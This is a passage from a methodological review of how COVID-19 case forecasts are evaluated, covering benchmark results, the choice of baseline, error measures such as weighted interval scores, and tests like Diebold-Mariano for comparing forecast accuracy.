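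With data up to January 2022, the combined forecast also had a lower one-week error (84,870) than Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher's method (93,645). For this test, they increased their method's smoothing strength from 10 to 100,000. This removed nearly all of the weekly change, so their forecast was almost the same as the last value, which had an error of 94,108. These results may not apply to cases, because deaths follow cases by several weeks and are therefore easier to forecast.

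### SpatialEpiBench

The most recent large test is much less favourable to complex models, even at short horizons. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) compared 14 methods on 11 datasets, including COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and influenza-like illness. Eleven were neural networks that used data from neighbouring regions. The other three were ARIMA, DLinear (a simple linear model) and a forecast that repeats the last observed value. Forecasts ranged from 1 to 28 days ahead for daily data and from 1 to 4 weeks ahead for weekly data.

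Each model took the last 12 observations as input and predicted one horizon directly. Lyu and colleagues retrained it from scratch every eight steps on the latest 100 observations, using the first 80% for training and the last 20% for validation. They chose the hyperparameters once, on the first window, and kept them for the rest of the test.

Every method was less accurate than repeating the last observed value on more than half of its forecasts, and almost all had larger errors overall. The same was true during outbreaks, when rising cases should have made a flat forecast least accurate. The models strongly underpredicted outbreaks, so they had not learned to extend growth. During a month-long wave in Missouri, for example, several predicted only small increases, and others reflected the wave only near its end.

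Repeating the last value sometimes beat the models by only a small margin. For daily US cases by state, seven days ahead, it had an error score of 0.792, compared with 0.812 for DLinear and 0.859 for the best network that used neighbouring states. Zeros and outliers partly explain why the models did worse. About 12% of the daily state counts were zeros, often because of how states reported cases. When Lyu and colleagues left out zeros and outliers and gave each model its best additions, such as weekday information, the models beat the last value at nearly every horizon on this dataset.

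The benchmark also left out the strongest simple methods from its set of 14, namely constant-growth and robust-trend forecasts of the kind that did well one week ahead in Europe. Its ARIMA model was a first-order autoregression, which usually pulls forecasts back towards the average of the training data and is therefore a poor choice when cases are climbing far above that average. The benchmark shows that these particular models often did worse than repeating the last value, but it does not show that extrapolating growth is useless.

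Four of the nine daily series were already smoothed, mostly with seven-day averages. This favours the last-value forecast at the shortest horizons, because neighbouring averages overlap. The test also used final versions of the data, so it did not include incomplete recent counts.

### Could reselection change the benchmark's result?

Fixing the hyperparameters after the first window may have disadvantaged the trained models. For US cases, that window probably covers the first months of 2020, when many states had few cases or none. Settings that worked then could easily be wrong for the winter wave.

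In two of the benchmark's other experiments, Lyu and colleagues tried several additions to each model, such as weekday information, a loss that ignores outliers, and penalties based on epidemic theory. Choosing the best combination for each method and dataset in hindsight reduced the error by 9% on average. Some methods then beat the baseline of repeating the last value, but many still did not. Reselecting the combination over time could in principle do better than one fixed choice, but a live forecaster would not know the best combination in advance.

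They also doubled the training history from 100 to 200 observations on five datasets, keeping the other settings. The error of the best method fell on two datasets, including from 0.914 to 0.818 for US cases, stayed the same on two, and rose on one. Neither history length was best on every dataset, so reselection might help. In four of the five comparisons, the best method was something other than repeating the last value, but picking the best of many methods after the test makes the trained models look better than they would in use.

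The validation data may be a larger problem. Lyu and colleagues do not mention refitting the models on the full window after validation. If they did not refit them, the newest data used to fit the parameters was at least 20 days old at each retraining and up to 27 days old before the next one. Growth can reverse in that time. Refitting on the newest data might therefore help more than reselecting the hyperparameters, most of which control the size and structure of the networks.

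Reselection alone would probably narrow the gap but not close it. The code is public, so a researcher could test this by repeating the grid search at every retraining and, in a separate run, refitting on the full window.

### The choice of baseline

How skilful a forecast appears depends on the baseline it is compared with. In Poland in late 2020, the teams' median forecast one week ahead had 50% less error than the last-value baseline and 22% less than the constant-growth baseline, but 86% more than the robust-trend baseline. In Germany, its error two weeks ahead was 15% higher than that of the last-value baseline and 15% lower than that of exponential smoothing.

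*Mind the Baseline* measured how the choice of baseline affects evaluation results, using ten baselines and data from COVID-19 and influenza forecast hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. None of the ten met all of the paper's criteria for a good reference. Changing the baseline can therefore reverse an evaluation's conclusion about whether most models beat it, even when the models and data stay the same.

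A suitable baseline also depends on the disease. Keyel and Kilpatrick, in *Better null models for assessing predictive accuracy of disease models*, compared ten baselines for human cases of West Nile virus, which is rare in most places. One of the strongest was a forecast that the disease would always be absent, which would be clearly unsuitable for daily COVID-19 cases in a large country.

Under the guidelines in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, researchers should compare their results with a benchmark where possible and justify their choice of benchmark. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* used a baseline supported by earlier work, but acknowledged that the right choice for an epidemic is not obvious.

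For daily forecasts up to 14 days ahead, a study should include at least the last value and a growth forecast, because the first does well on plateaus and at turning points and the second does well during steady growth. If reporting has a strong weekly pattern, both should use weekly averages or correct for the weekday. The researcher should choose the baselines before the test and report each one separately at every horizon. Comparing a model only with the baseline that turned out best would be unfair to the model, because nobody could have known which one that would be at the forecast origin.

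## Measuring error and testing whether a difference is real

The choice of error measure can change how good a model looks, even against a well-chosen baseline. The KTH study used percentage errors on cumulative counts, and these errors are small for almost any sensible forecast once the total is large.

### Small errors on a large total

Javid and colleagues used data up to 4 May 2020 to forecast that Sweden's total case count would be 23,039 on 5 May and 23,873 on 7 May. The reported totals were 23,216 and 24,623, so the second forecast was 3.0% too low. But the two forecasts imply 834 new cases between those days, which is 41% below the 1,407 that Sweden reported.

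The table repeats the calculation for all six Swedish forecasts whose outcomes the paper reports. Each rise is counted from the previous target day.

| Data up to | Target day | Forecast total | Reported total | Error | Forecast rise | Reported rise | Error in rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 5 May | 23,039 | 23,216 | 0.8% | – | – | – |
| 4 May | 7 May | 23,873 | 24,623 | 3.0% | 834 | 1,407 | 41% too low |
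| 4 May | 11 May | 26,184 | 26,670 | 1.8% | 2,311 | 2,047 | 13% too high |
| 12 May | 13 May | 27,737 | 27,909 | 0.6% | – | – | – |
| 12 May | 15 May | 28,522 | 29,207 | 2.3% | 785 | 1,298 | 40% too low |
| 12 May | 19 May | 30,841 | 30,799 | 0.1% | 2,319 | 1,592 | 46% too high |

The forecast for 19 May looks almost perfect, although the forecast path leading to it was badly wrong. Javid and colleagues trained a separate network for each horizon, so nothing kept the three forecasts consistent with one another.

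Let $C$ be the total on the target day and $N$ the number of new cases since the forecast origin. Then

$$\frac{\hat{C} - C}{C} = \frac{\hat{N} - N}{N} \times \frac{N}{C}.$$

The percentage error on the total equals the percentage error on the new cases multiplied by the new cases' share of the total. A forecast that missed half of the Swedish cases reported between 11 and 19 May would have had an error of only 6.7% on the total. The network's average seven-day error for Sweden in the last round was 1.6%, which corresponds to roughly 14% of a week's new cases, a respectable but much less striking result.

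A very simple forecast does about as well on this measure. Sweden's total rose by 576 a day between 5 and 11 May. Adding 576 a day to the total for 11 May gives errors of 0.3%, 0.8% and 1.5% for 13, 15 and 19 May. This forecast is more accurate than the network's for the first two dates, even though it uses data that are a day older. Three forecasts for one country are weak evidence about which method is better, but they show that errors of 1% or 2% were easy to achieve.

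Absolute and squared errors do not have this problem because the latest total cancels out. A forecast that misses the total by 500 cases also misses the number of new cases by 500.

Fitting a model to cumulative counts causes a separate problem from scoring it on them. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three levels of reporting noise and fitted a transmission model separately to the weekly and cumulative counts. Both fits estimated the reproduction number about correctly on average, but the 99% confidence intervals from the cumulative fits contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

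The causes are correlated errors and misleadingly smooth data, as with a cubic fitted to totals. King and colleagues conclude that modellers should never fit to cumulative data.

Published Ebola estimates show the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compared 16 country-level estimates of the reproduction number and found that the median interval was about 85% narrower when modellers used cumulative counts. The models differed in other ways too, so cumulative counts may not explain the whole difference.

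The KTH models produced single numbers without intervals, so this kind of overconfidence could not show up in their results. Intervals added in the usual way would probably be much too narrow.

### What each measure rewards

Suppose a forecaster believes that the count in two weeks follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The best single number to report depends on the error measure.

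| Measure | Formula | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | $\lvert y - \hat{y}\rvert$ | 1,000 |
| Squared error | $(y - \hat{y})^2$ | 1,133 |
| Percentage error | $100\,\lvert y - \hat{y}\rvert / y$ | 779 |
| Scaled error | $\lvert y - \hat{y}\rvert / q$ | 1,000 |
| Absolute log error | $\lvert \ln y - \ln \hat{y}\rvert$ | 1,000 |

Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast is the mean, which a few very high outcomes pull above the median. Percentage error favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high has no limit. A researcher who chooses settings by their percentage error on new cases will therefore tend to favour settings that underpredict.

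The scaled error divides the forecast error by $q$, the average absolute change from one day to the next in the training data. A scaled error below 1 means that the forecast did better than the last-value baseline typically did one day ahead, so values above 1 are normal for 14-day forecasts. Scaling makes errors comparable between large and small countries. But if the training window covers a summer with few cases, $q$ is very small and the scaled errors at the start of the next wave are very large.

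The measures differ most when counts range over orders of magnitude. Suppose a model forecasts 50 cases at the start of a wave, when 100 occur, and 15,000 at the peak, when 10,000 occur. Both forecasts have a percentage error of 50%. The absolute error is 100 times as large at the peak as at the start, and the squared error is 10,000 times as large. On the log scale, the error at the start is larger, at 0.69 compared with 0.41. Ranking models by squared error over a whole year therefore mostly compares them around the peaks. This may suit a hospital worried about running out of beds, but not an official who wants early warning of a new wave.

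Absolute error also penalizes overestimating growth more than underestimating it by the same amount. Bosse and colleagues show that, for a forecast $h$ days ahead, underestimating the growth rate by $\epsilon$ gives an error $e^{-\epsilon h}$ times as large as overestimating it by $\epsilon$. If cases stay at 1,000 for two weeks, a forecaster who expected a 5% daily decline is off by 503 cases, while one who expected 5% daily growth is off by 1,014. Both have an error of 0.7 on the log scale.

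### Scoring a range of outcomes

For a central prediction interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated probability of $1 - \alpha$ (so $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval), the interval score is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l - y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y - u,\,0).$$

The first term penalizes width, and the other two penalize a count that falls below or above the interval. The *weighted interval score* combines $K$ intervals with the median $m$. In the form used in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, it is

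$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}\lvert y - m\rvert + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With no intervals, this is just the absolute error. The table compares two forecasts with the same median of 300 cases.

| Forecast | 50% interval | 95% interval | Score if 300 cases occur | Score if 600 cases occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 250 to 350 | 150 to 500 | 13.5 | 213.5 |
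| Wide | 200 to 450 | 100 to 900 | 33.0 | 153.0 |

The wide forecast loses about 20 points when the median is right and gains about 60 when cases unexpectedly double. This is how a flat baseline with wide intervals could beat most of the US teams even while cases were rising.

The weighted interval score is *proper*, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Bosse and colleagues warn that it can stop being proper if a researcher divides it by the count that later occurred, as a percentage error does. It also stops being proper if the researcher takes its logarithm. In their simulations, overconfident models then did best. Taking the logarithms of the forecasts and counts before scoring them keeps the score proper.

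### Scoring on the log scale

Bosse and colleagues tested this on seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, in 32 countries from March 2021 to December 2022. On the original scale, a country's average score mostly reflected how many cases it had. Under the power relationship described earlier, the expected two-week score for a forecast of 100,000 cases is about 3,200 times that for a forecast of 10. Taking square roots before scoring reduces the ratio to somewhat more than ten, and taking logs reduces it to about two.

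For any one target, the models usually ranked similarly on both scales. When scores were averaged over many dates and countries, the models' relative performance differed considerably between the scales, especially at longer horizons. The rankings thus changed mainly because the two scales weight weeks and countries differently.

Log scores have their own weakness at low counts. With the usual offset of 1 added to every count, forecasting 10 cases when none occur is penalized as much as forecasting 1,110 when 100 occur. A larger offset reduces the penalty, while an offset of 0.001 gave the smallest countries the most weight. This weakness matters more for daily counts than for weekly ones, because a daily zero often means only that an office was closed.

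Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on the log scale as a complement to scores on the original scale. Reporting both seems right for forecasts up to 14 days ahead. If a method leads on one scale and trails on the other, it probably does well in one phase of the epidemic and badly in another.

### How many independent errors there are

If daily reselection has a lower average error than fixed settings in a 31-day test, on any error scale, the difference could still be due to chance because the forecasts overlap.

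Two 14-day forecasts made a day apart share 13 of their 14 days, so an unexpected change on any of those days affects both errors. In the simplest case, each day adds an independent random change to the log count, and the errors of forecasts made $j$ days apart have a correlation of $1 - j/14$. The average error of 31 consecutive daily forecasts is then about as precise as the average of 2.6 independent errors. For squared errors, the equivalent number of independent errors is about 4.

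By the formula used earlier for US states, 12 countries whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.8 independent countries. The KTH test has 372 errors at each horizon, but on these assumptions its 14-day errors provide about as much information as seven independent errors.

### The Diebold-Mariano test

The standard test of whether two forecasting methods differ in accuracy comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*. It needs only the two methods' errors and works with any error measure. The errors can be biased, non-normal and correlated both over time and between the two methods.

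For each origin $n$, let $d_n$ be the first method's loss minus the second's, where the loss is the chosen error measure. If the methods are equally accurate, $d_n$ is zero on average. The test divides the observed average $\bar{d}$ by its standard error:

$$\mathrm{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{V}/N}}, \qquad \hat{V} = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_j.$$

Here $N$ is the number of origins, $\hat{\gamma}_0$ is the variance of the differences, and $\hat{\gamma}_j$ is the covariance between differences $j$ days apart. The covariances correct for overlap between forecasts. They stop at $h - 1$ days because the errors of an ideal $h$-day forecast are uncorrelated once the forecasts no longer overlap.

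The correction can make a significant result insignificant. Suppose one method leads by 0.4 standard deviations of $d_n$ over 31 origins. Ignoring the overlap gives a statistic of 2.2, above the 5% significance threshold of 1.96. If the differences have the correlations described above, the true standard error is almost 3.5 times as large, and the statistic falls to 0.65.

In practice, the researcher has to estimate 13 covariances from 31 numbers, which cannot be done well. The estimate of $\hat{V}$ can even be negative. Software documentation from Aptech gives a common small-sample correction, which multiplies the statistic by

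$$\sqrt{\frac{N + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/N}{N}}.$$

For 31 origins and a 14-day horizon, this factor is 0.56, so the correction nearly halves the statistic.

Another approach is to accept that the estimated variance is unreliable and require a larger test statistic. Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues do this for tests with 20 weekly forecasts in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (2021). They give covariances at short lags more weight than those at long lags, which keeps the estimated variance positive, and raise the threshold from 1.96 to 2.57. Their formula gives a threshold of about 3.3 for 31 daily forecasts if the weights extend over 14 days.

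When forecasts cover several countries, a researcher can average the loss differences across countries at each forecast origin and test the resulting single series. This avoids counting forecast failures that happen in several countries at once as separate evidence.

These corrections prevent false confidence, but they don't add information. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead of 0.4 standard deviations, a test needs about 49 independent differences. If the overlap makes 14 daily forecasts worth about one independent forecast, the test needs about 686 days of forecasts for one country. No test could have shown which model was better from one month of 14-day forecasts in spring 2020 unless the lead was very large.

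### Testing a whole forecasting method

A researcher who compares daily reselection with fixed settings may use the same model in both. The test that Giacomini and White (2003) developed in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* suits this comparison because it evaluates the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, the way its parameters are estimated and the choice of training window. An earlier approach compared how well models would forecast if their true parameters were known. A correct model can forecast worse than a cruder one if its parameters are hard to estimate from 14 counts.

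Their null hypothesis is that nothing known at the forecast origin helps predict which method will do better:

$$E\left[d_n \mid \text{information available on day } n\right] = 0.$$

The researcher chooses a few quantities known on day $n$, such as the current growth rate, and puts them in a vector $\mathbf{x}_n$ with the number 1. If the hypothesis is true, the products $\mathbf{z}_n = \mathbf{x}_n d_n$ average zero. The test statistic is

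$$N\,\bar{\mathbf{z}}^\top\hat{\Omega}^{-1}\bar{\mathbf{z}},$$

where $\hat{\Omega}$ estimates the variance of the products and includes their covariances when forecasts overlap. The researcher compares the statistic with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each quantity in $\mathbf{x}_n$. With only the number 1 in the vector, the test asks about average accuracy, much like the Diebold-Mariano test.

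Including the growth rate would be useful for epidemics, because the test could then detect that the trend forecast does better in fast growth and the last-value forecast on plateaus, even though the two might have the same average error over a year. Giacomini and White also suggest regressing past loss differences on $\mathbf{x}_n$ and using whichever method the regression predicts will have the lower loss that day. This is another form of daily reselection, based on the state of the epidemic instead of recent scores alone, and it would need its own test on later data.

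The theory allows both the data's behaviour and the window length to change over time, provided the window length has a maximum. A forecaster can therefore reselect daily from windows of 7, 14 and 28 days, but cannot use an expanding window. The KTH study's cubic would qualify if its candidate windows were limited in length. Its neural network seems to train on all data since the first case, which would rule it out.

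The null hypothesis is also very strict. Giacomini and White prove that, when errors are squared and the two forecasts differ, it holds only if the expected count is exactly halfway between them every day. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* argues that this condition cannot hold when both methods use a rolling window. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, set out to show that the hypothesis can hold, and how unlikely that is. A rejection alone therefore provides little information, and the size of the average difference and how it varies with growth are more informative.

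Rossi and Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Window Size Choice*, warn that repeating a test for different window sizes can amount to data snooping. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Rossi and Inoue propose evaluating a wide range of windows together.

### A lead that changes over time

An average can hide a lead that changes hands. Giacomini and Rossi (2007), in *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments*, proposed a *fluctuation test*, which calculates the lead separately in a moving block of $m$ forecasts:

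$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block around } t} d_j.$$

Here $\hat{\sigma}^2$ estimates the variance of the differences, allowing for their correlation. The researcher plots $F_t$ over time between two boundary lines. If $F_t$ crosses either line, the test rejects the hypothesis that the methods were equally accurate throughout. The lines are set for the whole plot to account for the many blocks examined.

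A related test checks for a single reversal in the relative accuracy of two forecasts. Rossi (2021) explains in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that it computes a statistic for every possible reversal date and uses the largest. For the dollar-pound exchange rate, tests of average accuracy found no significant difference between an economic model and a last-value forecast. Rossi attributes this to reversals in their relative accuracy.

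Rossi also points out that a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. Finding that cases grew faster in October than in June does not prove that a different window would have produced better forecasts, so the researcher has to test the forecast losses directly.

Choosing the block length is difficult for 14-day forecasts. A block of 28 origins contains only about two separate 14-day periods, so its average is very noisy. The average over a block of 100 is more precise, but the block may cover both a rise and a decline, which would hide a difference between them. In the earlier noise-free example, the last-value baseline led for 18 consecutive origins around each peak, a run too short for either block to isolate.

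The fluctuation test seems better suited to lasting changes in relative accuracy, such as one method falling behind after a new variant arrives. If the more accurate method changes during every wave, including the growth rate in the Giacomini-White test is probably more useful, because it combines evidence from all the peaks.

### US deaths, one to four weeks ahead

Coroneo and colleagues applied the Diebold-Mariano test to forecasts of cumulative US COVID-19 deaths from June 2020 to March 2021. They chose deaths partly because they considered death counts more accurate than case counts. They compared forecasts from the eight teams that had submitted every week against a quadratic curve fitted to the last five weekly totals. If the curve forecast a falling total, they used the latest total instead.

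The errors became much more variable in November 2020, so two waves were tested separately, with 20 forecasts in each. The table shows how many of the eight teams had a squared error significantly different from the quadratic's at the 5% level, using the version of the test with a threshold of 2.57.

| Horizon | First wave: better | First wave: worse | Second wave: better | Second wave: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
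| 1 week | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 weeks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 weeks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one-week-ahead forecasts, every team had a larger average squared error than the quadratic in both waves. With a different variance estimate, only one team was significantly worse in each wave, so the evidence that the quadratic was better is weaker than the evidence that no team beat it. The CDC's combined forecast significantly beat the quadratic three and four weeks ahead in the first wave, but not in the second.

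The quadratic forecast got worse quickly at longer horizons, as the theory of polynomial forecasts predicts. The standard deviation of its errors rose from 2,211 deaths at one week to 13,860 at four weeks, while the combined forecast's rose from 3,246 to 7,286.

Coroneo and colleagues also tried three other loss functions. Absolute and percentage errors gave much the same results as squared errors. Their percentage error divides by the week's new deaths instead of the total, which avoids the problem with the Swedish figures. The third function penalized underprediction more heavily. With it, almost no differences at horizons beyond one week were significant at the 5% level, probably because most teams had forecast too few deaths.

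The teams' errors were also more persistent than the basic Diebold-Mariano correction assumes. One-week forecasts do not overlap, so an ideal forecast's errors would be uncorrelated from week to week. For one team, the correlation over the whole period was 0.83. The larger errors in the second wave may explain some of this, but stopping the correction at lag $h - 1$ still seems risky for epidemics.

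The result for one week ahead probably carries over broadly to cases, because recent counts contain much of the useful information over such a short period and a complex model can easily add more error than it removes. But daily cases are noisier than weekly death totals, so a quadratic would be a poor simple method for them. The German and Polish results also show that teams could beat some simple case forecasts one week ahead.

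The teams' success at three and four weeks is less likely to carry over to case forecasts, because models of deaths can use cases already reported and case forecasts have no equally strong early signal. In the first wave, Coroneo and colleagues found the fewest significant differences at two weeks, the horizon of most interest here. With only 20 forecasts per wave, however, their tests could easily have missed moderate differences.
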